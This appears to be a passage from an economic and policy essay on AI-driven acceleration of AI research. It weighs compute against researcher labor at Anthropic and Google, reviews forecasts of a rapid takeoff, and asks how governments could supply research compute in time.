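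The acceleration at Anthropic looks like evidence that labor can replace compute to some extent, because a tenfold gain in labor would have done little if compute had been fixed and labor couldn't replace it. But Anthropic was also getting more chips, so its compute wasn't fixed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Growth in compute for experiments still could.

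Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. Allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. One version of his model raises labor to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With those exponents, 2.5 times the experiment compute would make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast. He concludes that rules limiting research compute would be effective. By the same reasoning, a government that wanted faster progress should supply more research compute.

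Google's experience is harder to interpret. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

Yet in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help greatly with those tasks without yet speeding up the whole process, so both statements may be true. The October finding deserves more weight as a description of Google's progress up to that point, because it came from a formal assessment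 and Kavukcuoglu has a commercial reason to emphasize AI's contribution.

The evidence from Anthropic fits an elasticity near 1 better than either extreme. Its researchers seem to have gained a lot from AI, but Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to growth in research compute. If the elasticity is near 1, 2.5 times the experiment compute would make algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast. That would shorten the nine months in the earlier example by three, or by about two if the chips took time to put to use.

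### Months of takeoff and years of construction

If research accelerates that quickly, a government that waits for proof will have no time to build data centers or chip plants. During a nine-month takeoff, its main way to give the leading project more compute would be to take it from other users.

Some of those users are inside the project. The leading company in AI 2027 could double its experiment compute without a merger by raising the share of compute it uses for experiments from 35% to 70%, but it would have to stop most of its training or most of its service to customers. The government could compensate it for the lost revenue, which would take effect faster than funding construction.

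Chips ordered before takeoff would also keep arriving. On Dean's forecast, the leading company's compute would grow 2.5-fold in nine months, the same increase the August plan would have produced at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland leave this growth out of their takeoff forecast. A government could increase this growth by paying for extra capacity two years earlier, but it would have to do so before knowing when takeoff would begin.

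Current forecasts of that date differ by years. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the reported acceleration several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. The forecasts of mid-2031 and late 2032 were made before METR's findings at Anthropic, and their dates may be too late. A program that started in early 2027 could open its first large data centers in 2029, in time for a takeoff in the early 2030s but more than a year after Cotra's extrapolated date.
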